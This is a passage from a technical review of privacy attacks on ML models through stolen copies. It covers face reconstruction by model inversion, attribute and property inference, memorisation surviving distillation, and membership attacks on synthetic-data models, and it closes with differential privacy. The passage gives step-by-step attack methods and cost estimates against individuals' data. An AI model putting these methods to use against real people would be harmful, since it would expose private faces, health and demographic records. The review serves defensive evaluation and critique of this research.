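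SMILE's best results are 44% with the CelebA generator and 74% with FFHQ, but they come from copies with different architectures. A real attacker can't check the results against private photographs, so wouldn't know which architecture to choose. With the CelebA generator, SMILE's lead over RLBMI is less than one person out of 49. SMILE's clear improvement is that it needs fewer queries. At $0.001 per query, reconstructing 50 faces would cost $52.50 with SMILE and $4,000 with RLBMI.

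These figures use 1,000 queries for the final search, as in the paper's comparison of query counts. One passage in the method description gives a budget of 2,500 instead. If that is correct, 50 faces would take 127,500 queries, still far fewer than either direct attack.

The results vary considerably between targets. On SphereFace, which recognises 10,575 people from the CASIA dataset, SMILE reached between 39% and 52% with the CelebA generator, depending on the copy. PPA reached 57% with full access to the target, and RLBMI failed for all 49 people. With its best copy, SMILE did almost as well in the black-box setting as PPA did in the white-box setting.

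But SMILE's results don't measure what an attacker can get from a copy alone, because they also depend on a final search. SMILE's white-box step is the Mirror attack, which reached 63% on the target with the CelebA generator. A direct comparison would need Mirror's result on the copy without the final search, which Li and colleagues do not report for these 49 people. They say the faces found on the copy often match the intended person's features poorly and need the final search to improve them.

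The closest they come is an experiment with label-only access, in which they trained copies on the target's labels, skipped the final search, and attacked the people whose labels the target had returned most often. With 2,500 labels, attack accuracy against the ResNet50 was between 16% and 27%, depending on the generator and the copy. With 20,000 labels, the best copy reached 37%. These people were the easiest to attack, so the figures would be lower for people chosen at random, but a copy trained on the target's full scores might do better.

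SMILE's final search also gives up a benefit of copying, because it sends the target about 1,000 faces that increasingly resemble the victim. With LOKT, the target's owner never sees queries aimed at a particular person. Li and colleagues point out that a provider could notice many similar faces and block the attacker, although 1,000 are harder to notice than RLBMI's 80,000.

### What a reconstructed face reveals

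LOKT and SMILE recover a representative image of a person, as the older search over pixels does. Liu and Zhu distinguish this from reconstructing a particular input. The representative image need not be an average of the person's photographs.

The search favours whatever raises the recogniser's confidence, including features that distinguish Alice from the other people it was trained to recognise. If she is the only one with red hair, making the hair red may raise its confidence even if the rest of the face is wrong. The realism of the result comes from the generator, so a modern attack can produce a sharp portrait of someone who doesn't exist. The blur in a face from the 2015 attack was at least a visible sign that the reconstruction was uncertain.

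A representative image does less harm when a class covers many people. An attack on the "pneumonia" class of the hospital's radiograph classifier would produce a typical radiograph of pneumonia. Nguyen and colleagues expect their findings to extend to healthcare data but tested only faces.

### When the evaluator is wrong

The evaluator can accept a face that looks nothing like the person. Li and colleagues show badly distorted images from RLBMI that the evaluator assigned to the intended person with high confidence. They suspect that the long search had found adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit a classifier's quirks to get a particular answer. The target and the evaluator learned the same task from the same photographs, so an adversarial example for one often works on the other. To reduce this problem, SMILE keeps its latent codes close to those that the generator normally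 uses. Its narrow lead over RLBMI in attack accuracy may therefore understate how much better its faces are.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, examined how common such mistakes are. They showed each reconstruction to Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that accepts images, next to four real photographs of the intended person, and asked whether it was the same individual. On real photographs from FaceScrub, Gemini said yes to 94% of matching pairs and 4% of non-matching ones. The table shows four of the 27 white-box experiments that Ho and colleagues re-evaluated:

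| Attack | Private photographs | Generator's training images | Success by the standard evaluator | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA, other people | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | Faces in artworks | 72.5% | 1.6% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where the evaluator accepted nearly three-quarters of the faces produced by a generator trained on artworks, but Gemini accepted almost none of them.

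Ho and colleagues then tested the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected in a PPA experiment, and the evaluator still assigned 89% of them to the intended person. As a control, they paired ordinary portraits with randomly chosen people, and the evaluator accepted only 0.9% of those pairs. They conclude that many of the false successes contain adversarial features. The control exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because a rejected reconstruction may still resemble the intended person a little, while a random portrait usually doesn't. A fairer control would use portraits of people who resemble the intended person.

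Gemini's verdicts can also be wrong. Ho and colleagues had four people judge 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Measured against these human judgments, the false-positive rate was 44% for the standard evaluator and 15% for Gemini, although another of their tables gives 23% for Gemini. Measured against Gemini's verdicts, the standard evaluator's false-positive rate ranged from 41% to over 99% for target models without special defences against inversion. Gemini may therefore be too strict and overstate the standard evaluator's false-positive rate, but the human judgments confirm that the evaluator does produce false positives.

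This inflation affects the numbers for the white-box attack, the attack on a copy and the direct attack. PLG-MI is the white-box attack used for LOKT's results, and PPA is the white-box attack that reached 100% in the SMILE experiments. There is no reason to expect the inflation to be the same for every attack, though if it were, attacks on the copies would still achieve about 95% of the white-box success on CelebA. An image found on a copy has to fool the copy, the target and the evaluator, and that requirement might filter out images that exploit the quirks of a single network. But searching on three copies at once could favour adversarial features that work on many networks.

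Another common measure is the distance to the nearest private photograph. On the first CelebA target, it was 1,103 for the white-box attack, 1,182 for LOKT and 1,284 for BREP-MI, the same order as for attack accuracy. But this measure compares images by the evaluator's internal features, which an adversarial image can also match, so it doesn't answer the question.

For 50 of the CelebA targets, Nguyen and colleagues showed workers on Mechanical Turk five real photographs of the person along with one reconstruction from LOKT and one from BREP-MI. The workers preferred LOKT's face 64% of the time. This supports the claim that copying gave better faces than the direct attack, but the workers had to choose one of the two, even if neither looked like the person. The workers in Fredrikson and colleagues' test could answer that nobody matched.

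## Inferring sensitive attributes and dataset properties through a copy

Attribute inference on a copy could reveal, for example, the gender of a person who wrote a review. He, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried this with stolen text classifiers in *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* They call their work the first study of privacy leakage from an extracted model, although Tramèr and colleagues had reconstructed faces from such a model six years earlier.

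### Reading a stolen text classifier

The targets were versions of BERT, a public language model, that He and colleagues had fine-tuned (trained further) to classify texts. BERT turns a text into a long list of numbers, its representation, and a final layer turns the representation into class probabilities. A customer sees only the probabilities, but a thief can read the copy's representations as well. The attack has three steps:

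1. The attacker makes the copy by fine-tuning a public BERT model on the probabilities the target returns.
2. The attacker runs texts by people of known gender through the copy, and trains a small classifier to predict gender from the representations.
3. The attacker runs a text from the target's training set through the copy and applies this classifier to its representation.

He et al. used three datasets. The first contains reviews by US users of the website Trustpilot, and the target model rates each review on a five-point scale. The second contains blog posts on ten topics. In both, the attacker infers the author's gender and age. The third, AG News, contains articles on four topics, and the attacker infers which of five frequently mentioned people an article names.

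They trained each target on half of a dataset and used the other half to train the attribute classifier. The attacker's queries came from that second half, from Amazon reviews, or from news articles by CNN and the Daily Mail. The table shows the attack's success when the attacker sent as many outside texts as the target had trained on. F1 combines the share of names the attack finds with the share of its reported names that are correct.

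| Method | Trustpilot (accuracy) | Blog posts (accuracy) | AG News (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common value | 61.9% | 50.4% | 50.1% |
| Public BERT, without fine-tuning | 50.6% | 56.0% | 30.6% |
| Copy made with texts from the same dataset | 63.8% | 65.6% | 84.3% |
| Copy made with Amazon reviews | 64.0% | 65.7% | 82.1% |
| Copy made with news articles | 63.1% | 66.1% | 84.2% |

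He and colleagues conclude that the target's predictions inadvertently capture sensitive information about users. They describe the attack on AG News as 3.57 to 4.97 times more effective than the baselines, but these figures compare failure rates. The attack's best F1 score, 86.1%, is 1.7 times the score from guessing the most common value and 2.8 times the score from the public BERT.

### Whether the copy beat a direct attack

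He and colleagues do not report an attack that uses the target's returned probabilities, so their results do not show whether the copy helped. They also do not report the white-box attack on the target's own representations.

An attack through the copy would probably have beaten a direct attack on the returned probabilities. Two political articles that name different politicians can get the same four topic probabilities, while their representations may differ a great deal. This would not break the information limit, because the attacker supplies auxiliary data, namely the text, the public BERT model and thousands of examples with known attributes. Beating the direct attack would therefore be weak evidence that anything had leaked from the target. A better test is whether the attacker does worse without querying the target.

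### What the target contributed

The copy's representation of a review could reveal the reviewer's gender because the target learned something from its private reviews, or because BERT, even without those reviews, represents aspects of writing style that correlate with gender. The attacker has about 11,000 Trustpilot reviews of known gender from which to learn that correlation.

The public BERT baseline should distinguish between these explanations, but its results are suspiciously poor. On Trustpilot its accuracy was 50.6%, while always guessing the most common value would have scored 61.9%. A classifier trained on 11,000 examples should learn to do at least that well, so the low score probably reflects how He and colleagues trained the classifier rather than what BERT's representations contain. Fine-tuning can also make representations easier for a small classifier to use, regardless of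 where the labels come from. A fairer baseline would be a BERT model fine-tuned on the same texts with labels from a source other than the target model.

The number of queries is more informative. With about 355 news articles as queries, the copy of the blog classifier assigned 18% of test posts to the right topic, compared with 97% for the target. The attribute attack on this copy was still right 64.4% of the time. With 50 times as many queries, the copy's topic accuracy rose to 88%, but the attack's accuracy barely changed, at 64.6%. On Trustpilot, the attack's accuracy fell slightly, from 65.0% to 63.2%, as the number of Amazon reviews used as queries rose from a tenth to five times the size of the target's training set. If the attack depended on private information in the target's answers, its accuracy should have risen with more queries.

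He and colleagues tested flattening the target's probabilities as a defence, but it raised the F1 score on AG News from 84.2% to 88.7%. They suspect that less confident answers leak more. However, attackers could have flattened the probabilities themselves, so the flattened answers contain no extra information about the training data. The way the attacker trains the copy evidently affects how easily a classifier can extract information from it.

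On Trustpilot, there may be no leak. He and colleagues list a standard deviation for the distribution of each attribute. If this is the standard deviation of the counts of the attribute's two values, the most common gender accounts for about 63.7% of the target's training reviews and the most common age group for 63.0%. When the copy was made with texts from the same dataset, the attack was right 63.6% of the time for gender and 62.9% for age, so its classifier may have learned only to guess the most common value. The same problem affects their finding that unevenly distributed attributes leak more, since such attributes are easier to guess without any model.

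The AG News results are much further above the baselines, but the paper does not describe removing the names from the articles. If the names stayed in, an attacker with the text could just read them.

### Attribute inference as imputation

Statisticians have long filled in missing entries from the known ones, which they call imputation. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, use it as the baseline for attribute inference. If $v$ is the known part of a record and $t$ the missing value, imputation picks

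$$\arg\max_t \Pr[t \mid v] ,$$

and an attack has to do better than this for access to the model to matter.

One target model, trained on 50,000 Texas hospital records, predicted a patient's surgical procedure. Another, trained on 50,000 census records, predicted whether a person earns more than $90,000. From 10,000 hospital training records with ethnicity missing, the attacker had to pick the 100 most likely to belong to Hispanic patients. The census task was the same, except that race was missing and the attacker had to pick records of Asian people. About 28% of the hospital records belonged to Hispanic patients, and about 6% of the census records belonged to Asian people.

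The black-box attack works like the earlier smoking example. The attacker fills in "Hispanic" and checks the target model's confidence in the patient's known procedure. On its own, the attack was right for 28% of the chosen patients, no better than picking at random.

The white-box attack looks for neurons that respond to the attribute. The attacker takes records of known ethnicity and changes the ethnicity entry in each to "Hispanic". Any neuron that is still more active on the truly Hispanic records must be responding to other features that correlate with ethnicity. The attacker picks the ten neurons most strongly correlated with ethnicity and ranks the candidates by a weighted average of those neurons' activations.

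The table shows the share of the 100 chosen records that had the sensitive value. The attacker also had some complete records from the same distribution, and both attacks in the table combine the model's signal with imputation.

| Dataset | Attacker's complete records | Imputation alone | With black-box access | With white-box access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| Hospital | 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
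| Hospital | 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |
| Census | 5,000 | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Census | 500 | 25% | 27% | 85% |
| Census | 50 | 55% | 60% | 73% |

With 5,000 records, access to the model added nothing beyond the margin of error. With fewer, black-box access added little, but white-box access often helped a great deal. (Imputation on the census data did worse with 500 records than with 50, which suggests that this baseline was unstable.)

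Even the white-box gains came from what the model had learned about the population. Jayaraman and Evans found that the white-box attack identified an average of 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation missed. After they removed these patients from the training set and retrained the model, 23 of them remained exposed and 11 others became exposed. When they trained with differential privacy, the attack was right for 49% of chosen records from the training set and 48% of those from outside it.

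Inferences of this kind are not leaks under Nasr and colleagues' definition, but Jayaraman and Evans still regard them as a privacy risk when the population's statistics are not public. Such an inference harms the patient as much as a leak would, and the patient cannot prevent it by withholding their own record.

He and colleagues gave their attacker between about 3,500 and 11,000 labelled texts. With that many, imputation may do as well as any attack. They also ran the attack only on texts from the target's training set. Without results for other texts, we cannot tell whether the copy revealed anything about the people whose writing the target was trained on.

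An attacker with only 50 labelled records has more to gain from a copy. The white-box attack selects its ten neurons separately in each model, so it can work on a copy that has different neurons from the target, as long as some respond to the same correlations. A copy that predicts the same surgical procedures may well develop such neurons, but Jayaraman and Evans did not run the attack on copies, so this is untested.

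### Inferring a property of the whole training set

In property inference, the attacker might want to know whether 50% or 20% of a hospital's patients were women. In the original method, the attacker trains a second classifier, the meta-classifier, to tell from a shadow model's weights whether it was trained on data with 50% or 20% women.

The order of a network's neurons is arbitrary, so the same pattern can appear in different places in different shadow models. *Lessons Learned* (2022) describes a solution by Ganju and colleagues. In simplified form, the meta-classifier processes each neuron's weights $w$ with a small network $\phi$ for its layer, adds up the results within the layer, and combines the $n$ layers with another network $\rho$:

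$$\rho\Big(\sum_i \phi_1\big(w_i^{(1)}\big), \; \dots, \; \sum_i \phi_n\big(w_i^{(n)}\big)\Big) .$$

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so neither does the result.

More recent attacks work without the weights. Liu and colleagues train their meta-classifier on the shadow models' outputs. Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, check which group of shadow models gives answers more like the target's. They measure how far a shadow model $M$ is from the target $f$ by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over a set of inputs $X$:

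$$D(M, f) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_c M(x)_c \log \frac{M(x)_c}{f(x)_c} ,$$

where $c$ runs over the classes. If the 20% models are closer to the target on average, the attacker guesses 20%. The table compares this attack with the weight-reading one on five of the twelve tasks they tested. In each case the attacker had to tell a share of 50% from a share of 20%, and random guessing would be right half the time.

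| Target's task | Property | Attack using outputs | Attack using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical procedure, Texas hospital records | Share of women | 89.3% | 50.0% |
| Income, census records | Share of women | 89.8% | 78.6% |
| Age group, hand X-rays | Share of women | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Smiling or not, celebrity photographs | Share of women | 89.6% | 57.6% |
| Mouth open or not, celebrity photographs | Share with wavy hair | 56.8% | 92.0% |

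The output-based attack did better on ten of the twelve tasks. Suri and colleagues estimate that its success on the hospital records is equivalent to seeing about two records drawn at random from the training distribution. That estimate seems low, because someone who counted the women in a random sample would need about 14 records to be right 89% of the time. Both numbers are tiny compared with the size of a hospital's training set.

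*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk because it reveals nothing specific to one person. This is reasonable for a property like the share of women in the training data. But Alice's membership in the training data reveals her diagnosis only to someone who knows that all the patients in it have diabetes, and an attacker could learn that through property inference.

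### Whether the property survives copying

No published work appears to have tested property inference on a stolen copy. The output-based attack should still work well on a copy, because a property of the whole training set affects many answers. Suppose that training on fewer women shifts the target's answers by 0.01 on average, while individual answers vary by about 0.1 for other reasons. One answer reveals almost nothing about the shift. If the variation were independent across answers, the average of 10,000 answers would vary by only 0.001, a tenth of the shift. But retraining a model changes many answers together, so averaging helps less. Still, a copy can reproduce the overall shift even if it is wrong about many individual patients, which would make it useless for membership inference.

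Weight-reading is more doubtful because the attacker trains the copy on their own inputs. A meta-classifier built from ordinary shadow models might measure the share of women among the attacker's queries instead of among the hospital's patients. The attacker could correct for this as End-to-End LiRA does, by copying every shadow model with the same queries and training the meta-classifier on the copies' weights. The wavy-hair task would be a good test because the target's weights revealed far more in that task than the output-based attack could find.

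Using a copy of a different type from the target could cause further problems. Suri and colleagues found that the success of their output-based attack varied widely when the shadow models and target had different architectures, though the attack could still work when the target returned only labels.

The output-based attack may not need the copy either. The attacker can run the shadow models on the inputs in the query record and compare their outputs with the target's recorded outputs. A copy would help only if the attacker could no longer query the target and wanted to test a property for which the record had too few suitable inputs.

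## Memorised records in copies of generative models

A stolen classifier may reveal that a hospital trained on a particular patient's record, but it outputs only labels and probabilities. A generative model outputs text, images or tables, which can include training records. If the hospital's language model has memorised a discharge letter, a copy of the model might be able to reproduce it.

### How outsiders copy language models

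A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In soft distillation, the attacker trains the copy to match the target's probabilities at each position of a text, as with a classifier but with tokens in place of classes. In hard distillation, the attacker sends prompts to the target, collects the text it generates, and trains the copy to predict that text. This works even if the service returns no probabilities.

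Anthropic's accusations suggest that outsiders do this on a very large scale. It reported 16 million exchanges in February 2026, and later figures are higher. In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from its Claude models (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). ClawBeat's news summary *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts a single Alibaba campaign at 151 million exchanges. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new countermeasures had cut harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent.

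These are one company's accusations and estimates, and like the February ones they concern capabilities, not the recovery of Claude's training data. According to ClawBeat, some of the prompts came from users' conversations with the accused companies' own models, so the copies learned from Claude's answers to outside prompts. The two most detailed studies of memorisation in copies instead used the target model's own training inputs, which an outsider usually doesn't have.

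### Measuring memorisation

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) give a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and have it continue with the most probable token at each step. They count the passage as memorised if the next 50 tokens all match the original.

*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) uses two measures. An exact match means that the model translates a training sentence exactly as in the training data, which need not involve memorisation because a short sentence may have only one natural translation. Extractive memorisation is stricter, since the model must produce the full training translation even when at least the last quarter of the source sentence is missing. For example, a model translated a Polish phrase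 as "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" even without the words for "in football".

Both studies compare a copy with a baseline, a model of the same size trained directly on the original data. Their results point in opposite directions:

| | Dankers and Raunak | Borkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Translation, five language directions | Continuing web text |
| Target's training data | 12 to 48 million sentence pairs | 1 million passages of 256 tokens |
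| Target | Transformer-large | Pythia, 12 billion parameters |
| Copy and baseline | Transformer-base | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters |
| Material for training the copy | Target's translations of its own training sentences | Target's probabilities on its own training passages |
| Share of training data the target reproduced | 18.4% (exact matches) | 0.33% (50 tokens) |
| Copy compared with baseline | 3.4% more exact matches, 57% more extractive memorisation | 58% fewer memorised passages |

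The percentages in the last row are relative differences. From English to German, the copy exactly matched 11.1% of the training translations and the baseline 10.7%. The copies also translated new text better than the baselines, which could produce a few more exact matches without any memorisation. Better translation is less likely to explain the difference in extractive memorisation, where the English-to-German copy memorised about 22,000 translations, compared with 12,000 for the baseline and 36,000 for the target. Still, the copy's 22,000 are only about one in 2,200 of the 48 million translations.

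### What the figure of 18 passages counts

Borkar and colleagues also counted the passages that the target had memorised but the baseline had not. There were 1,955, and the copy had memorised only 18 of them. This figure leaves out passages that the baseline also found easy to memorise:

| Passages the target memorised | Number | Also memorised by the copy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline memorised them too | 1,372 | 676 | 49% |
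| Baseline did not | 1,955 | 18 | 0.9% |
| All | 3,327 | 694 | 21% |

The 0.9% is the right figure for a developer deciding whether to distil a model or train a small one directly on the data. For someone whose letter is among the 676, it makes no difference that a baseline would also have memorised it. If records the baseline would also have memorised are included, the copy kept about a fifth of what the target had memorised. But the copy was trained with the private passages themselves as context for the target's probabilities, so a copy made by an outsider without those passages would probably keep less.

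Borkar and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other model families. Passages memorised by the target and copy but not the baseline made up 13% of the OLMo-2 copy's memorised passages and 27% of the Qwen-3 copy's, compared with under 3% for Pythia. These shares are larger partly because the copies memorised so few passages overall. The OLMo-2 copy memorised only about 900, while its target memorised about 89,000. The OLMo-2 copy memorised roughly 0.1% of the passages that its target but not the baseline had memorised, and the Qwen-3 copy memorised between 2% and 3%.

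### Why the results differ

The obvious explanation is that one study used hard distillation and the other soft. Borkar and colleagues argue that soft distillation limits memorisation because a copy trained on probabilities can make a less certain prediction when it cannot match the target's confidence. Ordinary training pushes a small model to give a high probability to the actual next token, even in a passage it cannot predict from general patterns.

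They also tested hard distillation by having the target continue the first 50 tokens of each training passage and training a copy on the results. This copy memorised 0.07% of the passages, the same share as the soft-distilled copy and less than half the baseline's 0.17%. Hard distillation passed on more of the passages that only the target had memorised, 50 compared with 18 for soft distillation.

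The task probably matters more. The translation targets reproduced 18.4% of their training translations exactly, so the copies trained on a large amount of original text. Dankers and Raunak found that the targets' translations were less varied than the originals, which may have made them easier for a small copy to memorise. A 50-token continuation of web text has many more possible wordings, and the Pythia target rarely reproduced the original. Neither study tested this explanation directly. When the translation target chose its output from several candidate translations, the copies' extractive memorisation usually fell, in some cases to slightly below the baseline's.

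A copy can also memorise text that its target generated. In Dankers and Raunak's experiments, 59% of the examples that the copies had extractively memorised matched the target's translations rather than the original data. An attacker who extracts a sentence from a copy therefore cannot assume that it was in the private training set.

Unusual records seem less likely to survive copying word for word. Dankers and Raunak estimated how much each example depended on memorisation by comparing the probability of its translation $y$ under models trained with and without the example:

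$$\mathrm{CM}(x, y) = p_{\text{with}}(y \mid x) - p_{\text{without}}(y \mid x) .$$

A high value means a model can predict the translation only if it has trained on that example. The copies reproduced such translations less often than others. Borkar and colleagues similarly found that the passages their copies memorised were unusually easy to compress, which generally means they were repetitive. If this holds for medical text, a copy is more likely to reproduce a standard consent form than the details of a rare case.

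### Copies trained on other people's prompts

In both studies, the copy learned from the target's answers to the target's training inputs. Zhang and colleagues come closer to model stealing, because they trained their language-model copies on instructions that were not in the target's private data. Besides the membership tests described earlier, they gave each model the start of a private record and counted how many of the next 32 tokens it reproduced.

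They report that the copies memorised 11.35% of the samples that the target had memorised, but this figure is the share of samples for which the copy and the target reproduced the same number of tokens. If each model reproduced only three tokens of a sample, it would count towards the 11.35%, although neither had reproduced the whole sample.

Some of the matches may not involve memorisation. The copies reproduced the most text on classification tasks and on questions about a supplied passage. A classification answer may have only a few possible wordings, and a model can often answer a question about a passage by quoting the passage. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the copies with similar models that had never learned from the target. Their results therefore provide little evidence that a thief could recover whole records from a copy.

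Membership inference gave almost the opposite ranking. It worked best on creative writing, general questions and brainstorming, with AUCs close to 0.90 on the copies, and worst on classification, summarisation and questions about a supplied passage, with AUCs below 0.60. A copy may therefore reveal that a record was in the training set without reproducing it. Distillation temperature can also affect the two risks differently. Borkar and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduced word-for-word memorisation, whereas Jagielski and colleagues had found that it increased membership leakage.

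An attacker might also use a different model family for the copy. When Borkar and colleagues trained Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 baselines on the same passages, no two families memorised the same passage. A copy from a different family might therefore retain fewer of the target's memorised passages, but these studies always used the same family for both.

### When the target's output contains training data

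An attacker may not need a copy to obtain memorised text. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave the public model OLMo 2 only the markers that precede a user's message, and the model wrote both a question and its answer. The researchers generated a million samples this way and searched the 939,000 examples used for one stage of the model's training for the closest match to each.

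Barbero and colleagues measured similarity in meaning because comparing strings missed many close matches. For example, one generated arithmetic problem had the same question, correct answer and worked solution as a training example but different wrong options. It scored 0.99 out of 1 for similarity in meaning and 0.70 for similarity in wording. They estimate that string matching would have missed at least nine-tenths of the data that could be extracted.

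They conclude that training a copy on a model's output is partly training on the model's original data. If so, the attacker already has that data in the query record, and making the copy reveals nothing more. The method also needs control over the formatting around a user's message, which closed commercial services do not normally allow.

Similarity in meaning suits their purpose, which was to find out whether a competitor could obtain useful training examples, but it is weaker evidence of a privacy breach. Two discharge letters can have the same structure and describe the same treatment but belong to different patients, and the model may get the identifying details wrong.

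### Traces in newly generated answers

A language model can also reveal a record through its confidence in certain words, without reciting it. This happened in Lu and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, in which a teacher model with confidential reference answers corrected a student model's own answers (on-policy distillation). A hospital might use this method to train a student on case descriptions while showing the doctors' notes only to the teacher.

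The attack looks through eight newly generated answers for tokens on which the student is more confident than every reference model trained without the record. For a token $y_t$ in a generated answer to question $x$, the gap is

$$d_t = \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \max_k \, \log p_k(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) ,$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before that token and $k$ runs over the reference models. If the student gives a token a probability of 60% and the most confident reference model gives it 40%, the gap is about 0.41. The membership score is the average gap, with negative gaps given only a small weight.

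For one student trained on mathematics, this attack had an AUC of 0.916, while an attack using the student's loss on the reference answer had an AUC of 0.516. Averaging the student's loss over newly generated answers gave an AUC of 0.502, which is no better than guessing. The useful evidence was in the few tokens with large positive gaps, and about 83% of those with the largest gaps came from members. The AUC was still at least 0.899 when Lu and colleagues replaced the student's answers with ones written by the teacher or by two other models.

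Hiding the probabilities weakened the attack but did not stop it. The attacker can instead give the student the beginning of an answer and check whether its most likely next token matches the one in the answer. Across fifteen students, this text-only attack had a mean AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.875 with probabilities. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found between 8% and 41% of members.

Unlike stolen copies, these students trained on the questions from the private records. The institution that holds those records also runs the distillation, and the attacker only queries the finished student. The attacker already has the question and reference answer they want to test, as well as the teacher, the student's starting model, the training settings and similar data.

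The AUC of 0.875 therefore does not estimate how much a stolen model would leak, but the study suggests that tests of stolen models could be improved by also examining newly generated answers. The attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran on their copies scored the text of the private records, and may have missed evidence in such answers.

### FERMI: local models trained on synthetic tables

An attacker can also copy a generative model without sending it any queries, if its owner has published enough of its output. Hospitals and banks sometimes release synthetic tables in place of real records, and diffusion models are now a leading way to generate such tables. In *FERMI*, Mahyar, Shafieinejad and colleagues (2026) trained local diffusion models on released synthetic tables and used them to run a membership attack that normally needs the target's parameters.

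A diffusion model learns by adding random noise $\varepsilon$ to a real row $x_0$ and trying to predict the noise from the result. At noise level $t$, the noisy row and the loss are

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \varepsilon , \qquad \ell(x_0, t, \varepsilon) = \big\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ gets smaller as the noise increases. The loss tends to be lower for rows in the training set. A white-box attacker can compute it for many noise levels and many random draws of noise, and train a classifier to recognise the pattern of losses typical of members.

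FERMI adds information from linked tables. A hospital may store patients in one table and their households in another. Diffusion models trained on the joined tables usually reveal more about membership, but the attacker may have only one row about Alice and nothing about her household. The attack gets around this in four steps:

1. The attacker takes linked tables about other people and trains some shadow models on the patient table alone and others on the joined tables.
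2. The attacker trains a network, called the mapper, to predict a row's losses on the joined-table models from its losses on the single-table models.
3. The attacker trains a membership classifier on the mapper's predictions.
4. The attacker computes the losses for Alice's row on the target model, passes them through the mapper and applies the classifier.

The last step requires the target's parameters, so in the black-box version the attacker trains local models on the released synthetic table and computes the losses with them instead. If the target has memorised Alice's row, some synthetic rows should resemble it, which should lower the local models' loss on her real row.

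Mahyar and colleagues tested the black-box version on one type of diffusion model, TabDDPM, trained on Californian census records. The table below compares it with the white-box version on the same kind of target. The "joined tables" attack assumes the attacker also has the linked information for each person being tested and can attack a model trained on the joined tables.

| Attack | Members found at a 10% false positive rate, white-box | Same, through local models | Members found at a 1% false positive rate, white-box | Same, through local models |
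|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single table | 64.0% | 34.8% | 45.6% | 25.0% |
| FERMI | 72.2% | 42.4% | 49.6% | 29.2% |
| Joined tables | 99.2% | 49.6% | 90.8% | about 42% |

FERMI's AUC was 0.915 with the target's parameters and 0.725 with the local models, so the attack kept about 54% of its advantage over guessing. The joined-tables attack's AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.755. A local model can therefore learn membership information from a published table, even when the attacker never chooses an input or sees a probability.

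The mapper's benefit is less certain. Through local models, FERMI's AUC was only 0.038 higher than the single-table attack's, and its results varied by about as much across the five targets. The figures at a 1% false positive rate are especially rough, because the test for each target included only 100 non-members, so that rate allowed only one false positive.

TabDDPM was also the easiest of the three model types to attack. On TabSyn, which compresses each row before adding noise, even the joined-tables attack with full access to the parameters had an AUC of at most 0.574. A local copy of TabSyn would therefore have revealed very little about which records were in the training data.

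The black-box comparison also lacks an attack that uses the synthetic table directly, such as checking whether any synthetic row is unusually close to Alice's. So it is unclear whether training local models revealed more than the attacker could have learned from the published rows alone.

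## Defences and whether they hold for the copy

The hospital can protect its patients when it trains the model, when the model returns an answer, and when someone asks to use the service. A defence at any of these points may stop a direct attack but fail to stop an attack on a copy, which the hospital doesn't control.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy comes with a proof that covers every possible copy. It applies to training algorithms that involve chance, so that two runs on the same data can produce different models. Such an algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible models,

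$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

Suppose $D$ contains Alice's record and $D'$ does not. Her record can then make any outcome at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. Developers usually achieve this with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each training step, they compute each record's gradient separately, shorten any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and add random noise to the sum of the gradients.

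To see why the guarantee extends to a copy, follow one attack from start to finish. The attacker queries the target, trains a copy on the answers, attacks the copy and concludes "member" or "non-member". Let $S$ be the set of target models for which this whole procedure ends in "member". The definition holds for every set of models, including this one, so

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \mathrm{FPR} + \delta .$$

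If the attacker uses random numbers, the inequality holds for each possible draw and therefore on average. The argument holds for any copy architecture, number of queries or attack. Researchers call this property post-processing, meaning that no later computation on a private output can weaken its guarantee. The data processing limit ensures only that a copy reveals no more than the answers and the attacker's other data, while differential privacy also limits how much the answers can reveal about one record.

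Exchanging $D$ and $D'$ gives a second inequality, which sets a lower bound on how often the attacker misses a member. When $\delta = 0$, the two inequalities together cap the attack's accuracy at $e^{\varepsilon}/(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$ on an equal mix of members and non-members.

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible accuracy | Most members an attack can find at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
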